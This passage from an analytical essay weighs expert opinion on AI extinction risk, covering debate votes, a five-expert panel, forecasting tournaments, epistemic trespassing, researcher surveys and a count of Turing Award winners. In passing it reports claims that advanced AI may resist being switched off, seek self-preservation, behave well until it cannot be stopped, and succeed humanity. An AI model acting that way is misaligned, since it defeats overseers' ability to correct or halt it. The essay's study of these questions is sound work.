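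So the vote is hardly evidence even that LeCun and Mitchell argued better. It can't show who was right, because the audience weren't AI experts and were judging about 90 minutes of talk. The same applies to other Munk votes, such as the one in 2013 when the audience swung 28 points in favour of the motion that men are obsolete.

### Asking five experts

Another way to present expert opinion is to ask a handful of academics and publish the tally. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, and three of the five academics said no.

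| Expert | Area of work | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Snoswell | AI accountability | No | Current AI is brittle, and the danger lies in human choices |
| Sarah Vivienne Bentley | Responsible innovation | No | Any threat comes from the people who make and govern AI |
| Simon Coghlan | Digital ethics | No | There is little evidence that dangerous superintelligence is coming soon |
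| Niusha Shafiabady | Computational intelligence | Yes | More capable AI is easier to misuse and harder to control |
| Seyedali Mirjalili | Artificial intelligence | Yes | People may use AI for war and mass surveillance |

The article doesn't explain how these five were chosen. All of them worked at Australian institutions, which suggests they were picked more for convenience than to represent the field. Judging by their job titles, the two who work on AI itself said yes, and the three who work on accountability, innovation and ethics said no. This split is awkward for a skeptic who cites the panel but also thinks the public should listen to the people closest to the technology.

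Five people would be too few even if an editor had chosen them at random. If 70% of all experts would answer yes, most of a random five would still answer no about one time in six.

The five also agreed more than the tally suggests. Bentley and Mirjalili both thought the danger came mainly from people, but on that basis she answered no and he answered yes. If the question had been whether people could destroy civilisation with the help of AI, Bentley might well have said yes, which would have flipped the majority.

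Snoswell and Shafiabady gave opposite answers. Snoswell relied on his own account of how AI works and cited no other experts, while Shafiabady cited the hundreds of people who had signed the statement on extinction risk, along with surveys in which researchers' median estimate was about 5%. Coghlan, a skeptic, also appealed to authority, writing that "many experts" consider the intelligence of generative AI seriously limited. That claim is about current systems, so a researcher could accept it and still worry about later ones.

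Other outlets republished the panel under opposing headlines. A New Zealand site titled it *Two out of five experts say artificial intelligence will kill us all*, although neither of the two had said so, and Shafiabady had written that catastrophe isn't inevitable. The headline of Startup Daily's *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025) included "60% said no", which presents three people's answers as if they were a poll result.

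### The charge of inconsistency

Risk proponents accuse skeptics of citing LeCun's standing as a pioneer while treating the equal standing of Hinton and Bengio as irrelevant. Clear published examples are harder to find than one would expect from this accusation. A personal blog post, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023), comes close. The blogger calls the warnings from Hinton and Bengio irresponsible "hysteria", then approvingly quotes a passage that introduces LeCun as a Turing Award winner. The post's heading says that Hinton and Bengio won the award too, so it doesn't mislead readers about their credentials, but the blogger never explains why LeCun is the one to believe. One obscure post is also weak evidence about skeptics in general.

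The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give a better example in *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security that first appeared in the New York Times. They tell readers to look for the motives behind what people say about AI. Hinton and Bengio, they write, seem "deeply invested" in the idea that their creations have no limits. But they treat motive as a qualification in the critics of present-day harms, with whom they mostly agree, saying that insight into what algorithmic oppression feels like often motivates these critics. Schneier and Sanders also write that the roboticist Rodney Brooks "has pointed out" that people will see existential risks coming in time, which presents his claim as a fact even though it is a forecast, like Hinton's warning.

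They do question the motives of other groups, including companies that want regulation and people who talk about an arms race with China. Their essay is still selective on this point. If creating deep learning makes people overrate it, LeCun's judgment should be as suspect as that of the other two, yet he isn't alarmed.

Skeptics are also accused of trusting a majority of researchers when it is calm and rejecting it when it is worried. Ng did repeat Manning's claim about a quiet majority, which included no count. Several researchers then rejected a survey that did count opinions, the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, said he had declined to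 take part because many of the questions were asked from a doomer's perspective. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that researchers' opinions on existential risk deserve at least one survey and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction.

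Dietterich's objection is fair, but it applies equally to Manning's majority, since people busy building useful software aren't doing a careful risk analysis either. The charge of selectivity applies only if one person uses both arguments, and Ng and Dietterich are different people. It does apply to any reader who agrees with Manning and then dismisses the survey because its respondents were guessing.

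Correcting a misquoted survey isn't a selective appeal to authority, because a person can do it without having any opinion on whether researchers should be trusted. In May 2023, Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* criticised Tegmark and others for repeating the claim that its title rejects, and Mitchell published a fact-check of that claim. The figure came from an earlier survey that only 17% of the invited researchers had answered, so it described the people who replied and not AI researchers in general.

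The best reply to the charge is that most skeptics don't rest their case on expert authority. LeCun argues from engineering, and Mitchell argues from what language models lack. When they or Ng mention other experts, they are usually responding to a claim that experts agree about the danger. People who warn of AI catastrophe defend their own lists of names in the same way, as Scott Alexander did in 2015, and skeptics are entitled to the same defence.

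Some skeptics go beyond rebuttal and claim that most experts agree with them. MacDonald, in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, quotes one who opposes regulating AI research over "comic-book fantasies" and says that all the "real AI experts" the speaker knows seem to agree, with two or three exceptions. This is weak evidence of a majority, because people tend to know colleagues who think as they do, and the word "real" lets the speaker exclude anyone who disagrees.

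Skeptics also have a harder time with rebuttal than Alexander did, since he needed only a few names. A consensus can exist despite a few dissenters, even famous ones, so LeCun and Ng can't show that there is none just by disagreeing with it. They also need some idea of what the rest of the field thinks. In June 2023, according to Analytics India Magazine, Ng and Hinton agreed that AI researchers needed to reach a consensus like the one climate scientists have on climate change.

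## The view that nobody is an expert on AI extinction risk

Some people reject the experts on both sides, arguing that even the most distinguished scientists don't know enough to put a probability on human extinction from AI. By September 2026 this view was common in the mainstream press. Axios wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

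The most detailed argument for this view comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments acting on forecasts of existential risk, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, everyone would ask for their evidence. They don't object to academics or companies making forecasts of existential risk, and they agree that people can in principle give a probability to a unique event.

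Some people who hold this view think a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past cases, by deducing it from a theory, or by having a good forecasting record. They argue that none of these works for AI extinction.

### Past cases, theory and track records

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who make up what forecasters call a reference class. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, argues that even strange political events have reference classes. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but it would also have been a failed negotiation and a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics but think AI extinction is much further from anything in the past. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. We can't learn from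 any of them whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments do, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

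Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project that forecasts smaller AI disasters as well as huge ones, because people can observe the smaller ones and may learn from them about the rest. This would help if large AI disasters were bigger versions of small ones, but an AI that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause no smaller disasters first.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone with a good track record of predicting elections wouldn't convince anyone that aliens are about to land. They also argue that scoring systems barely penalize forecasters for overestimating rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way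 of grading forecasts.

I think this overstates the difficulty. They assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of noise. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and the two would agree on nearly all of those. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough, and somebody could write that many. The harder problem is that skill at predicting events such as volcanic eruptions and bank failures may not carry over to AI extinction, so the argument about track records largely reduces to the one about the missing reference class. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that we still need to learn how their performance declines on less traditional ones.

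In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that people take estimates of extinction risk seriously, even with no data behind them, because of the reputation of those who make them. Her example is Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign". In her view, the public is being asked to trust the source and not the method.

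That describes deference fairly, but deference can be reasonable if the source tends to be right, even when the source can't explain how. Shendruk says that studies show experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, and that combining baseless numbers only produces another. A large forecasting tournament provides some evidence on both points.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range predictions about world events. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

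Participants went through four stages, forecasting alone at first and later in teams. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so on distant questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that if careful thought leads people towards the truth, the best way to predict what others will say is to estimate the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that effort brings anyone closer to the truth about extinction. If it doesn't, people may score best by staying close to a number that everyone has already seen.

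The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, along with two sets of forecasts from 2026. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10% of the world's population.

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 5% | not given |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 12.3% | not given |

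In 2022, the AI experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. They also disagreed among themselves: a quarter of them put the probability at 0.25% or lower, and another quarter put it at 12% or higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor quote the institute's finding that months of debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants. They take this as a sign that there is little evidence to change anyone's mind. That is plausible, but the finding also suggests that neither group had much respect for the other's judgement. If I thought your judgement was as good as mine, and we still disagreed after hearing each other's reasons, I would probably move some way towards your view.

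The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later study of a smaller group, 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The skeptical participants, mostly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

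### How well both groups predicted AI progress

In September 2025 the institute published its first comparison of the tournament's forecasts with what happened, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* By then, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had considered 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

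All four results depended on how fast AI models would improve. Multiplying them together would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but it would count much the same mistake four times. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting too much progress, so they weren't underestimating technology in general.

These results count against Shendruk's claim that experts guess no better than anyone else, at least on short-range questions. Educated members of the public did far worse than experts or superforecasters, and a typical one would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants. The group's median forecast was also considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but combining forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares. Still, individual experts and superforecasters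 did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

Later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now regularly surveys more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reports that when more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed in December 2024, their median answer for a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd also compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had also underestimated it, and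 the heads of AI companies had overestimated it only a little.

Superforecasters have since caught up with the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring survey in which both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact, superforecasters by about twice as much. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do.

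### Does missing the pace of progress matter for extinction?

An estimate of extinction risk depends on how likely AI is to become powerful enough to kill everyone, and on how likely it would then be to do so. The forecasters' mistakes were about the first of these probabilities.

In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Rapid progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Without either assumption, the median is 5%, as the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports. An expert who shared all these median views and then became certain of rapid progress would therefore go from 5% to 10%, doubling the estimate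 but still leaving a 90% chance of no such catastrophe.

The same figures suggest that the pace of progress doesn't explain the whole gap in the 2022 tournament. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five, the ratio between the panel's rapid and slow cases, gives about 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%. Most of the remaining disagreement is probably about what powerful AI would do, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

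Accuracy on those questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. People who warn of AI catastrophe therefore can't claim that events have confirmed their extinction estimates, and skeptics can't cite the superforecasters' low estimate as the judgement of people with a better record.

The mistakes matter to people who were calm because they thought powerful AI was a long way off. Those people have lost much of their reason to be calm and need another. The mistakes don't weaken the position of someone who expected powerful AI soon but thought engineers would control it.

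The AI models' estimates in the table show that forecasting skill does little to resolve disagreement about this risk. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark by July 2026, yet the four models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### Katja Grace's defense of rough guesses

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, concedes in the organization's *FAQ* that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that they vary so widely that most individual answers must be fairly inaccurate. She still thinks people should hear the predictions.

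One of her reasons is that people have often assumed nobody working in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, she says, it would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured. Researchers' uncertainty shows that it isn't true, even if their exact estimates are poor.

Grace's argument is a good reply to anyone who felt safe because they thought the experts were calm. It doesn't work as well against Narayanan and Kapoor, because if researchers have no special insight into extinction, their calm would never have been a reason to feel safe, and learning that they are worried doesn't remove one. The argument works only if researchers know enough that they would probably be calm if the danger were easy to rule out. That seems likely to me, and it is a much weaker assumption than that they can tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

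Her other reason is that governments have to guess a technology's benefits and harms when they decide whether to rush or regulate it. She would prefer many informed people's guesses to the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

Suppose, for example, that a safety rule costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower than that, even if nobody has written down a number.

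Narayanan and Kapoor respond that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist, but it doesn't help with a rule like the one in my example, which is worthwhile only if the risk is above a certain level. In such cases they argue that the state can't legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone can accept that principle about legitimacy and still think the risk is 10%.

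Grace also discusses a more awkward experiment, in which a group of respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when researchers first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". A change that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that people who meant a tiny number would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines give similar figures to those who haven't, or somewhat higher ones. These replies are reasonable, but if other researchers got the same result with AI experts, it would be hard to treat a median of 5% as a meaningful measurement.

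### Is the view applied evenly?

If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say it is negligible either. A reader made a similar point in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking whether uncertainty "cuts both ways". The reader had noticed that the essay calls restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Knowing that would require some idea of what causes the risk and how much different policies change it.

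The essay shows other signs of unevenness. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody should take any of the tournament's numbers too seriously, but that if any deserve weight, the superforecasters' lower ones do, because trained forecasters have beaten subject experts in past research. That was a fair reason in 2024, though the institute's later check didn't find the same advantage. But it relies on a track record, and they had just argued that track records can't tell us whom to trust about AI extinction.

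They also list several ways in which forecasters might exaggerate the risk. For example, people who think AI will change the world tend to become AI researchers. In a footnote they say that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons for this less persuasive and leave them out. They explain that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. This is a defensible rule for governments, and they say they would reverse it if someone used low estimates to justify restrictions. But a burden of proof is only a rule for what to do when evidence is missing. It doesn't make the risk smaller, and a reader who sees only the reasons for exaggeration will probably conclude that the risk is small.

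A strange claim without evidence often deserves a very low probability, as with the aliens, and skeptics could say the same about AI extinction. The comparison is weaker for AI, because large companies are trying to build the technology in question. In the spring 2026 panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AI outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. Suppose someone accepts that figure and thinks extinction would require AI of this kind. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, they must believe that such AI would have less than about a 1 in 800 chance of killing everyone. The claim that nobody knows the risk doesn't justify a figure that low, though they may have other good reasons for it.

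The same argument applies to people at the other extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate Shendruk's table lists as more than 95%. Shendruk is fairly even-handed about the numbers, since she gives none of her own. But she also calls extinction a distraction from the harm AI is doing today, which makes sense only if the risk is small enough to set aside.

Polls of researchers raise a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent, because they say policymakers should ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' estimates. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who ran the University College London survey, are less consistent. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they criticize the AI Impacts survey for treating its respondents as people with privileged access to relevant knowledge. Yet they present their own finding, that only 3% of researchers named existential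 risk as their greatest worry, as "a corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on speculative long-term risks.

The finding that few researchers put extinction first can correct the impression, which someone might get from the news, that most of them worry about it above all else. It can do this even if researchers can't predict the future. But O'Donovan and colleagues also advise policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. If researchers have no special insight into extinction, the fact that few of them put it first gives policymakers no reason to put other harms first.

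## Who is qualified to judge the risk

Many people know something about part of the risk of human extinction from AI, even if nobody can estimate the whole. AI can cause an existential catastrophe only if it becomes powerful enough, people fail to keep it to its intended purposes, and governments and companies fail to stop it in time. Estimating the risk requires judging how likely each of these is and combining those judgments into a single probability, and no profession prepares people to do all of this.

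| Task | Useful knowledge | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how fast AI's abilities will grow | Results of training runs, including unpublished ones | Researchers at the leading AI companies |
| Judging whether people can keep AI to its purpose | Tests of how AI systems misbehave, and theory about why | AI safety researchers, security engineers |
| Judging how institutions would respond | How states and companies handled earlier dangers | Historians, political scientists, regulators |
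| Combining the answers | Practice at estimating risks that depend on one another | Risk analysts, forecasters |

Multiplying the specialists' answers can understate the risk even when each answer is correct, because fast progress can make failures of control and of institutions more likely at the same time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that powerful AI is certain to arrive and is equally likely to come quickly or slowly. If it comes quickly, control fails 40% of the time and institutions fail 50% of the time. If it comes slowly, each fails 10% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then half of 20% plus half of 1%, or 10.5%. A control specialist would correctly report an average failure rate of 25% and a political scientist 30%, but multiplying those gives only 7.5%.

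### Hinton and LeCun outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) examines experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne argues that experts need enough evidence to answer their field's questions and enough skill to interpret it. He calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. How likely AI is to cause human extinction is clearly such a question.

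Hinton and LeCun are experts on how neural networks learn, but neither is known for studying governments or estimating rare disasters. Both therefore go beyond their expertise when they estimate the overall risk from AI, which Hinton puts at 10% to 20% and LeCun, according to Field, puts below 1%.

Ballantyne thinks trespassers can defend a confident opinion by showing that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own field's evidence settles the question, or that their skills transfer, but that these defences rarely succeed. Skills transfer best between similar tasks. In one study he cites, historians who didn't specialise in American history interpreted documents about the Battle of Lexington better than high-school students did, but not as well as the specialists. Some of Hinton's and LeCun's skill at building neural networks probably carries over to controlling them, because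 the two subjects are related, but predicting what governments will do is a much less similar task.

LeCun's low estimate requires less outside knowledge than Hinton's higher one. A catastrophe requires all three parts to go wrong, so one reliable safeguard is enough to prevent it. If LeCun knew that engineers had more than a 99% chance of controlling powerful AI, he could put the risk below 1% without knowing anything about politics. To get 10%, Hinton needs all three parts to be fairly likely, for example 46% each. But LeCun would need very strong evidence to be 99% sure of a solution that, as he said in 2023, nobody had built. Hinton's weaker claim, that the risk isn't tiny, needs much less evidence, since even a 20% chance for each part gives a total risk of almost 1%.

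Ballantyne suggests that experts can stay within their field by making conditional claims. Hinton could say that an AI able to form its own subgoals would tend to resist being switched off, and LeCun could say that an AI without a drive to dominate wouldn't try to. A listener has more reason to defer to either claim than to an estimate of the probability of extinction.

Ballantyne also advises people never to trespass alone. Hinton and Bengio followed this advice in their 2024 Science article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, whose co-authors included the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the historian Yuval Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Collaborators from other fields can catch an outsider's mistakes, but less reliably if they joined because they already agreed.

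The charge of epistemic trespassing also assumes that a question belongs to some group of experts. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the blogger at Noahpinion asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. AI safety researchers have the best claim to expertise on extinction, but skeptics doubt that their theories amount to knowledge. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided trespassers know whom to defer to and take those people's opinions very seriously. Hinton and LeCun can both meet that condition without anyone first deciding which experts the question belongs to.

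In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) classify expertise by what a person can do with it. People with contributory expertise can advance a science, while people with interactional expertise can discuss it intelligently with those who do. People with referred expertise apply their experience of contributing to one science to another, as the manager of a large research project does. By this classification, Hinton and LeCun both have contributory expertise in neural networks, referred expertise in controlling powerful AI, and at most interactional expertise in government.

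Collins and Evans think people have put far too much trust in referred expertise. They write that scientists have nothing special to offer outside their specialisms. A reviewer in Physics World disagreed and argued that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had only learned to talk about them. This seems right for closely related subjects, and Hinton and LeCun deserve the same credit on that basis.

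Collins and Evans argue that experience matters more than credentials. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, local sheep farmers knew things about sheep and rainwater there that government scientists didn't. The farmers had contributory expertise without any qualifications, but the scientists were reluctant to listen to them. Similarly, a self-taught AI safety researcher might know more about controlling AI than a Turing Award winner. Long practice isn't enough to make someone an expert, though, since astrologers have it too. Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to tell which fields should count as expertise.

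### Does knowledge of AI safety make researchers worry?

If AI safety counts as a discipline, most AI researchers are outsiders to it. Field emailed his 2025 survey to 1,090 people, and 111 of them, about 10%, replied. Most of the people he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also invited about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. He counted anyone with at least one accepted paper or one year of relevant experience as an expert.

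Only 47% of Field's respondents knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. This is the challenge of making AI pursue human values and interests. The figure was 23% for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI that is more capable than people, and 21% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with almost any goal to seek things like self-preservation. Field writes that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in his data, 37% knew at least a little about it. The other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

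People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Many also didn't know specialist terms in their own subject. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more worried. The more familiar they were with instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect negative one). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% (about four people, if everyone answered) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

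Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and some make a career of it. Fewer than a dozen of Field's respondents were safety researchers, yet they could account for most of the correlation between familiarity and skepticism. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and familiarity made no difference to concern within either group, the whole sample would still show a correlation of about −0.17, by a rough calculation.

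Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning. If unfamiliarity with safety research explains skepticism, the same reasoning implies that unfamiliarity with machine learning explains concern. Anyone who accepts only one of these explanations needs a reason other than which side it helps.

An experiment could separate cause from effect, and Field ran a small one. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts: a passage by Stuart Russell, two other warnings about technology, and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. The experiment could have missed a real effect, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the last part of the survey.

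A better study would recruit researchers without mentioning AI safety and pay them to finish a several-week course. The organisers would randomly assign each person to study safety research, the best skeptical work or an unrelated topic in machine learning. They would test what people had learned, and measure their concern about AI risk before the course, just after it and a year later. If knowledge of safety research raises concern, the people who studied it should end up more worried than those who studied the unrelated topic. If knowledge and concern are linked only because worried people seek out the research, the two groups should end up about equally worried.

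The experiment includes a skeptical course because a well-argued course may persuade people even if its conclusion is false. If each course moved its students towards its own conclusion, the experiment would show that researchers can be persuaded, but not which side is right.

### Researchers at AI companies and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could take over AI research and so speed up its own development. These were the 25 who agreed out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve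 itself.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while university researchers more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does.

The interviewees offered several explanations. A former company researcher said that insiders had seen earlier objections to rapid progress proved wrong. Company leaders encourage staff to discuss self-improving AI, whereas an academic who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress also tend to join AI companies, and companies have a financial reason to exaggerate.

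Of these explanations, only direct experience makes company researchers better judges. It probably helps somewhat in judging the pace of progress. Todd compared forecasts and found that the heads of AI companies had recently been more accurate than other groups. But it doesn't make them experts on institutions. One company scientist predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept such AI to itself, but experience training AI models doesn't help with forecasting what the American government will do.

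The evidence for the divide comes from a small sample of 25 interviewees. Field and colleagues recruited ten of them through personal connections and recommendations, and used Anthropic's AI model Claude to sort the interviewees' positions into categories.

Some sociologists expect people closest to a technology to be more uncertain about it than people one step away. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the University College London survey, apply this idea to AI, citing MacKenzie's *The Certainty Trough* (1998). A plausible explanation from Collins and Evans is that scientists in the middle of a dispute keep hearing counter-arguments, while other scientists learn about it from summaries that leave out many of the doubts.

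O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports the idea that people who work closely on a technology are less certain about it, but they report no results comparing how certain people were with how closely they worked on AI. They found that researchers had many different worries, which doesn't show that the researchers were uncertain, because each could be sure of a different worry. The interviews fit the idea poorly, since the company researchers were closest to the most advanced AI and mostly saw a clear path ahead. But the interviews aren't a proper test either, because someone who sees obstacles can be just as certain as someone who sees a clear path.

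A direct test would be to ask researchers for ranges, such as the years by which they think AI has a 10% and a 90% chance of doing their job. If the idea is right, people who train the most advanced models should give wider ranges than researchers who only use them. That finding would be a reason to give less weight to the confidence of both Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and LeCun, who is pursuing a different design from today's language models.

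### Counting Turing Award winners

A prize is evidence of skill in the work it was awarded for. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award for "breakthroughs that have made deep neural networks a critical component of computing", according to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). The award is good evidence that they understand how AI gains abilities, but the citation doesn't mention safety, politics or forecasting.

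The familiar two-to-one count also leaves out other Turing Award winners. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Their work is arguably closer to the problem of controlling AI than Hinton's or LeCun's, because it concerns machines that pursue goals.

Sutton seems at first to be a clear skeptic of AI risk. He told BetaKit that "the concerns are overblown" (*New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*). Six months later in Shanghai, he said that organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025).

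But Sutton also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, because the most intelligent beings gain power over time. He encourages people to see this succession positively, while many risk proponents would call a handover to AI an existential catastrophe. He disagrees with them more about whether losing control would be bad than about whether it will happen, and a computer science prize gives nobody special authority on what is good or bad.

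The other three are harder to place:

- **Andrew Barto** has joined Sutton in criticising AI companies for testing their products too little and caring too much about profit, as heise's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments* describes. That isn't a view on extinction, so he shouldn't count for either side.
- **Judea Pearl** won the 2011 award for his work on reasoning about probability and causes. The LessWrong contributor who assessed the deep-learning pioneers described him as worried about AI, which is only a second-hand report.
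- **Andrew Yao**, a theorist of computation who won in 2000, co-wrote the Science article on extreme risks with Hinton and Bengio. He evidently takes such risks seriously, but co-writing an article doesn't reveal how likely he thinks they are.

The table shows how much the choice of laureates matters. It uses the same invented probabilities as the example of 20 experts, and the same assumption that the experts judge independently.

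| Laureates counted | Concerned | Not concerned | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three 2018 winners | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Adding Sutton | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Adding Sutton, Pearl and Yao | 4 | 2 | 5.4 |
| The same six, with Sutton counted as expecting a loss of control | 5 | 1 | 30 |

Moving Sutton from one column to the other makes the evidence more than five times as strong, though his opinions stay the same. Even this longer list includes only laureates whose views are easy to find. A fair count would require asking every living laureate how likely people are to lose control to AI and, separately, whether that would be bad.

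## What surveys of AI researchers show

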